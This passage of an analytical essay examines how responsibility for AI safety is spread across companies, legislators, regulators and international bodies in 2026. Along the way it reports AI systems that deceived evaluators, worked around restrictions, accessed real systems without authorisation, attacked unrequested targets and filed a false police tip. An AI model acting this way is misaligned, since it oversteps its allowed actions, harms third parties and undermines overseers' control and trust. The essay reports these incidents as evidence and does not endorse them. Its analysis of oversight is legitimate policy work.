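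News of the suit could increase or reduce other people's efforts. A worried citizen might learn from it whom to support and send Public Citizen $20, or she might decide that capable lawyers are handling the matter and put off writing to her representative. A campaign group could test this by mentioning the lawsuit in its appeal to only half its mailing list, then comparing how many people in each half write to Congress.

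## What AI companies do about a duty they share

The five developers that the nonprofits sued could make their own models safer without waiting for a court ruling, and experts assign them much of the duty to do so. Their executives often reply that governments or rivals must act too. This reply is evidence of diffusion of responsibility only if the company also does less because it expects the other party to deal with the risk, which is the third step of the test. A company may instead hold back because competition law forbids it to act jointly with its rivals, or because acting alone might lose it customers without reducing the danger.

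### Promises and how well companies keep them

By 2024, sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

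A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the figures may understate what companies did. Readers also cannot tell from the figures why companies fell short. Reliance on rivals is an unlikely reason for falling short on weight security, because OpenAI cannot guard Google's servers.

AI companies sometimes match each other's promises. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised almost at once to do the same.

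In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it a "race to the top" when one company's effort leads others to do more. He writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. This effect is the reverse of diffusion, but the account is Amodei's description of his own strategy, and a promise is easier to match than to keep. By November, Anthropic had at least begun working with the evaluators.

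### What companies want from governments

Anthropic and OpenAI both called for federal regulation in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared legislators to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted governments to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to Khan's (2026) analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports.

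The AI Daily Brief lists several objections to the employees' statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. This is true of each company's own models. Anthropic, for example, needs no law to withhold a model that fails its tests. But it cannot block a competitor's model, and a law could. A company can therefore want a law and still do its own share in the meantime. Amodei also described the machinery of policy as "slow and rickety", which suggests that he did not expect inspectors to take over Anthropic's safety work soon.

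The companies have been less enthusiastic about some actual bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic first opposed the bill and then reluctantly gave it hedged support. Anthropic said it changed its position because amendments had improved the bill. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill.

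A wish to avoid the bill's costs, or separate rules in each state, explains OpenAI's opposition better than diffusion of responsibility does, although its argument resembled diffusion by assigning the task to Congress. Congress had passed no comparable law, and a company that was merely relying on Congress would have had little reason to campaign against a state that was willing to act.

Critics suspect that companies that do ask for regulation want rules only large firms can afford to follow. Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). This dispute is about whom the rules would favour. Whether a company wants an advantage over smaller rivals or accepts a handicap, asking for rules does not mean it is leaving safety to the government.

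### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic reserved a similar option in its policy of October 2024, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger.

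These clauses let a company do less because a rival has already done less, whereas under diffusion of responsibility it would do less because it expected its rivals to do more. The clauses follow Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. If anybody can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, blocking the same help in another model may achieve little. The reasoning is weaker for dangers that add up, since two models that might escape human control are more dangerous than one, even if the first is already on sale.

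In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains the reason for this condition. A company that stopped alone would change who was in the lead, and the least careful developers might catch up. He cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked all laboratories to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

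Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems, and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company adds that it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated their pace. This implies that Anthropic works differently now than it would if its rivals agreed to slow down. The company is candidly describing a collective action problem, but its statement does not pass the third step, because Anthropic isn't counting on those rivals to remove the danger.

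### The request for an antitrust waiver

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if that incident had happened to it, which would keep other companies from treating it as only OpenAI's problem.

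Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would admit the embedded evaluators on its own, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step raised a legal problem because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

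The two men may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, applies to agreements. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, without hearing any justification. A joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of several ways to pause.

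| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Substantial, but easier to defend than a formal agreement |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High, because a court might condemn it without considering safety |
| A law requires companies to stop at a given level of danger | Largely none |

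Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause work, but they would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement. Even a court willing to hear the companies' reasons might reject them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would injure people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

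Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that an agreed slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign that they meant to go ahead. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are themselves a danger to safety.

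The lawsuit shows that the legal risk was more than a pretext, although filing it does not make the agreement illegal. It may also lead executives to stop answering one another's safety proposals in public. An American waiver would not have removed the risk everywhere. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed by competitors is for sustainability standards.

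Still, some cooperation went ahead without a waiver. The day after Altman's answer, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing. Guidance from regulators might be enough to remove that fear, and most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed such guidance but opposed a formal exemption.

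Others thought the companies wanted the exemption for its own sake. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one in his essay. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for safety agreements but opposes a general exemption, partly because it could provide cover for ordinary collusion.

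### Could one company slow down alone?

Competition keeps a company from slowing down by itself. Antitrust law is not the barrier, since a decision the company makes alone involves no agreement. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If a rival kept up that rate while one company paused for six months, the rival's models would end the pause able to handle tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long, and customers and investors would notice.

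But that is an argument against a long pause, not against every slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A company in the lead can slow down alone for a while before anyone overtakes it. Karpf's larger objection is to letting the industry police itself, however sincere Amodei may be.

Amodei answers in his November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. By his account, Anthropic's pace depends on its own judgment of the danger as well as on its rivals. Outsiders need some way to check that judgment, and the embedded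 evaluators could provide one.

The companies did not slow down in September because agreeing to do so together was legally risky, and doing so alone would have put either one at a competitive disadvantage. Neither was leaving the danger for the other to handle, so the dispute over the waiver does not pass the third step.

### Limits that each company could adopt

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that companies could use to pace themselves. The measure, called pretraining loss, records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then

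loss = −average of ln(*p*), and perplexity = *e*^loss

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki published perplexity figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

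On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a policy proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted AI companies to agree on these limits and demonstrate safeguards before each step up. But the limits would rise over time, and Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is close to right if each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, but too dismissive if somebody independent decides.

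Critics have a further reason for doubt because Brockman had personally helped to fund Leading the Future, the network that supported candidates in favour of rapid AI development. A person can want faster development now and limits later, but Brockman's money went towards faster development.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by putting more effort into that stage.

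This exchange looks less like waiting than the one in September. OpenAI disclosed commercially sensitive figures before any competitor had promised to do the same, and Anthropic followed within weeks. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That might reduce the antitrust risk but might not remove it, because the subscribers already allege in their lawsuit that one executive's public answer to another was an agreement. Publishing a curve also doesn't slow anything down. Earlier that month, both companies had signed the Paris Call, which set no common risk limits either.

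### Companies that held back on their own

OpenAI delayed a product without waiting for an agreement. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

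If OpenAI had been relying on regulators or rivals to prevent harm, it could have released the model. Withholding it could also have been good business, since customers don't want a deceptive model and a public failure would have been embarrassing. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The episode is evidence that OpenAI's own tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if the fix took a year and a competitor were about to overtake it.

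In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not make the suspension conditional on other companies doing the same, although testing models without the internet makes it harder to learn how they would behave with it.

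But the suspension came late. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The announcement that all internal evaluations had lost live access came ten weeks later.

### An open connection and a false tip

The July incident is a better candidate for diffusion of responsibility than anything in the slowdown dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Either organisation could presumably have checked the connection. If each skipped the check because it thought the other had isolated the environment, the case passes the third step. But the partner might, for example, have thought that Anthropic wanted the connection,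 in which case it wasn't relying on Anthropic to close it.

The actions that Anthropic disclosed in October included a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, which is compatible with the police's complaint. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam, but the company did not know for weeks that its model had contacted a murder investigation.

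A slow discovery is a shortfall in oversight, whatever caused it. The delay would pass the third step only if it resulted from reliance, for example if the people running the tests had left the logs unread because they expected a security team to read them. It would not pass if Anthropic had no system for spotting such actions, or if staff had too many logs to read. The delay alone is not enough to tell which of these was the cause. The spam label is also little reassurance, because the police website's filtering happened to catch the error and nobody had given the police the job of checking Anthropic's experiments.

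### Staff who speak up or leave

Employees are often the first people who could report a danger, and several made serious sacrifices to do so in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the surge of public attention in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei maintained in an essay that month that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied, according to *Digital Market Reports*, that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

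On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. The company had told Korbak that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

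These employees acted instead of leaving the matter to colleagues, but the dismissals may make those who remain less willing to do the same. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The volunteer's dilemma suggests how large this effect could be. In the earlier example of five engineers, if fear of dismissal doubled what each engineer expected to lose by reporting the flaw, the chance that nobody reports it would rise from 13% to 32%. Such fear would have the same effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees respond to what they believe happened.

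The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. People who leave can speak more freely and may draw public attention, as Coxon did. But they no longer see new test results, and the colleagues who stay may be less inclined to object.

Embedded evaluators could give employees a safer way to report problems. They could also diffuse responsibility if an engineer stays silent because she assumes METR will find the flaw. Companies could watch for this by comparing how many concerns staff raise before and after the evaluators arrive, although a fall might also mean there were fewer problems to report.

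### "We have a committee"

Organisations that use AI systems built by others face less dramatic versions of the same problem. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes three common answers from executives, managers and lawyers whom the columnist asked about responsibility for AI risk. The column is based on a practitioner's conversations and does not report how many people gave each answer.

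Companies first point to a committee of lawyers, technical staff and managers. The members have other jobs, however, and the committee usually only makes recommendations. If each member assumes that somebody else will follow up, the organisation can hold regular meetings about AI while nobody is able to approve or stop a particular tool.

The second is "IT says it's fine", which the columnist often heard in the public sector. An IT department can check whether a tool is secure and works with existing systems. It usually can't judge whether a lawyer may rely on the tool's summary of a case, or whether the tool's recommendations treat applicants fairly. The columnist warns that senior leaders may take technical approval to mean that oversight is complete.

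Some managers instead say, "We trust our people to use it responsibly." Employees then have to decide when to use AI and how to check its output. This can work if they are trained and know the decision is theirs. Without clear rules, it may be hard to tell after a mistake whether the employee or the organisation failed.

If the column is accurate, "IT says it's fine" passes the third step most clearly, because leaders stop asking about other risks when they believe IT has dealt with them. The product managers who told Smith and colleagues that they trusted other teams to have approved a launch gave the same reason for not acting. The committee passes only if its members or their bosses do less because it exists. Trust in employees may be reliance, sensible delegation or a lack of interest, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

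The columnist recommends naming an owner for AI risk and setting out when staff must report a problem to someone senior. An organisation could find out whether it needs these measures by asking each department which AI risks it believes another department has assessed, then checking with that department.

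## What governments and regulators do, and whom they wait for

A government, unlike a company, can require every AI developer within its borders to take the same precaution. It can also leave AI safety to others, relying on companies to follow voluntary codes, on another domestic body, such as a regulator or a state legislature, to act, or on other countries to move first. This is not always diffusion of responsibility, since a government may have chosen not to interfere, or may lack the staff or legal power to do more.

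### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls and hire an independent auditor to assess them. A committee of its own board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

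Trump appeared confident that the companies would do the job. Asked why anyone should trust them to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He also said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). In these remarks, Trump assigned the duty to the companies and expected them to carry it out, which are the first two steps of the test for harmful diffusion.

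The third step is more doubtful, because Trump had opposed regulation long before the companies promised him anything. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that he rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, and that he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" two weeks before the accord. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he said the same day that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". The vice president also presented limited regulation as a choice. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

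Trump also doubted that there was much to prevent. He said people who raised the dangers were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If he believed that, learning that the companies had broken their promises might not have changed his mind about regulation.

The accord is a weak basis for mutual policing. Its audits go to each company's own directors, so they do not let rivals inspect the company, and there is no fine for breaking a moral obligation. In the race model of Han and colleagues, promises reduced unsafe development because somebody punished those who broke them. The companies had also already adopted or committed to some of the promised measures. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate,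 including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

### Congress and the states

The accord gave members of Congress something to point to instead of a law. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but committed himself to no legislation, Roll Call reports. He talked about the industry's statement of principles rather than a future bill. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted to start by bringing companies together to work out which "self-imposed regs" they could accept. Johnson had already been deferring to the White House before the accord, so he might not have pursued legislation even without the companies' promises.

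That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

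Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, stopped Warner's bill by objecting to it. He argued that it gave the board and the department too much authority, and that federal standards also had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. His objection is poor evidence that he was leaving the problem to someone else, because he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risk with senators from both parties.

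Other senators doubted that Congress could act at all. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" asked Rick Scott, a Republican, after listing other things that Congress had failed to do. Scott resembles Olson's citizen, who does nothing because effort seems useless, more than a witness who expects another witness to help. His pessimism has some support. According to ABC News, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards in 2024, but there was little follow-up. Congress and the White House did act quickly, however, in the 2008 financial crisis and when COVID-19 arrived.

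In both of those emergencies, the damage was already clear. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz thought senators should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue after the election. Some House Democrats wanted to act sooner and asked Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Waiting for a disaster is a different mistake from waiting for someone else to act, and is closer to the one Yudkowsky warned about when he wrote that there would be no fire alarm.

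State legislatures have acted without waiting for Congress. California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). A year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) disputed that such an order could block the laws by itself. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 states were regulating AI more than before.

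This conflict is the reverse of diffusion of responsibility, since the federal government wants the states to stop regulating. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, and a court fight over Colorado's law continued. The danger to the public is that the administration could defeat the state laws before Congress passes a federal one, which would leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. Cruz's concern about a patchwork is a reason to replace the state laws with a national standard, but not to remove them without a replacement.

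### Britain's regulators and its AI Security Institute

The British government has divided responsibility for AI among its existing regulators. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave them five principles, including safety and fairness, to apply within their own fields. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in banks, the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices, Ofcom with online platforms, and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data. The white paper created no new AI regulator and, at first, no legal duty to follow the principles.

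Having each sector's regulator oversee AI in that sector makes sense for many everyday risks. A medical regulator knows far more than a general AI agency would about what a wrong diagnosis does to a patient. But a frontier model can be used in a bank, a hospital and a cyberattack, and a regulator with power over one of these uses may have none over the company that trained the model. Even if each regulator did its job properly, nobody might be responsible for the model itself.

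The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, studies AI models directly and has the expertise to test them for dangerous abilities, but it is not a regulator. It relies on companies to give it access voluntarily and cannot order them to delay a release or fix a fault. In 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release.

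The institute's access to some models has evidently improved. In December 2026, it reported that it had tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, and that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute could tell the public how dangerous that ability was, but withholding the models would have been OpenAI's decision.

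People may mistake this testing for approval. A hospital manager who reads that a government institute has examined a model may check it less carefully, even though the institute has not certified it for use in hospitals. In that case, the institute's testing, though useful, would cause some diffusion of responsibility. Researchers could find out how common the mistake is by asking buyers what they think the tests cover.

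### Who enforces the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission alone the power to enforce the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. Developers of these models therefore can't avoid scrutiny by playing national regulators off against each other. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

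The developers' duties took effect in August 2025. All developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

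The EU has postponed a different part of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety certification, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to appoint authorities.

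The EU was waiting for European standards organisations, to which it had left the technical details of the AI Act. Without their standards, companies could not be sure what the law required of them. But the delay also served legislators' aim of lowering the burden on business. If the standards did not arrive, the Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications instead of waiting.

| Jurisdiction | Main check on frontier developers | Can it compel them? |
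|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The companies' own auditors, under the accord | Not under the accord |
| California | State law on frontier models | Yes, to publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No, though other regulators can act on particular uses |
| European Union | European Commission | Yes, including by fines and orders to withdraw a model |

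In December 2026, the Commission had held its powers to compel for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it would use them against a large developer. But if a developer neglects its duties in Europe, the Commission is at least clearly responsible for responding.

### The argument from competition with China

Trump's main argument against slowing down was competition with China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang report that he accepted some regulation was necessary, without giving details, and thought that winning would itself help with the risks.

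People who make this argument don't assign China a duty or expect its help, so they are describing a collective action problem between countries, like the one between companies, rather than diffusion of responsibility.

The usual remedy for such a race is an agreement that both sides can verify. Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, but *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that Trump rejected such cooperation despite progress at their summit. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that China was meanwhile pursuing its own approach to AI governance. A president who expects his country to win has less interest in an agreement than one who fears a draw, so the US lead may make Trump less willing to negotiate when his bargaining position is strongest.

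Competition is a better argument against a long pause than against a modest rule. Suppose Warner's bill delayed every American release by the full 45 days. At METR's rate of one doubling every four months, a rival would gain a factor of about 2^(1.5/4), or 1.3. The delay would not grow, since the next model would also come out 45 days late, not 90. It would be shorter if the board did its work while the company ran its own tests. A country with a lead of more than 45 days could adopt such a rule and stay ahead. The bill might set American companies back further if the board's standards forced them to redesign their models.

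In the AP-NORC poll from the autumn, slightly under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control. Fortune quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who objected to the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it" and thought Americans could be more humane about AI. Her moral objection does not address the claim that a careless rival could take the lead, but it suggests that this argument has not persuaded everyone who has heard it.

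### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

Some governments have tried to act together without the two leading powers. On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and hold everyone in the field accountable according to their role. Developers also commit to having a way to shut down their models.

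Accounts differ on who signed. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. According to *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı), the Canadian prime minister's office described the list as open to new signatories. That could explain the extra countries, although the Dutch copy dates every signature to 9 November.

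The missing signatories matter more than the exact number who signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had both signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier. A promise by some developers only partly protects the public, because a single careless developer could cause the danger.

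The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states, "We all have a role in protecting our societies", and adds that no single actor can manage all the risks. That is true, but it could give each signatory an excuse to wait. The declaration does assign some specific tasks. For example, governments are to offer whistleblowers secure channels, and developers are to disclose their models' known risks.

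The tasks have no deadlines, however, and developers need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Where no such standards exist, a company can keep this promise without doing anything. The French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was too weak, and it was right on these points.

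Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres did set a deadline. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to tell each other about serious incidents and near misses, so that none had to face the same dangers alone.

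Guterres addressed his call to all member states, but he cannot compel any of them to act. Most have no frontier developer to regulate. A small country that waits for the United States, China or the EU may be judging its influence realistically, and it can still do useful work on how its own hospitals and banks use AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts the UN's proposal with the American accord, which relies mainly on self-regulation. If the United States keeps to that approach, other countries could agree on a framework by November 2027 and still have little control over most of the leading developers.

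### The strike on a school in Minab

The day after his speech in Barbados, Guterres told the UN Security Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability" in war, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was speaking about warfare in general, but one strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how many parties may have to answer for a single harm.

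A strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Newsweek* reported in November that the US military had used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

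Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *The Next Web* reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. These statements don't show who was to blame, or whether anyone was less careful beforehand because they relied on someone else.

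### Why governments hold back

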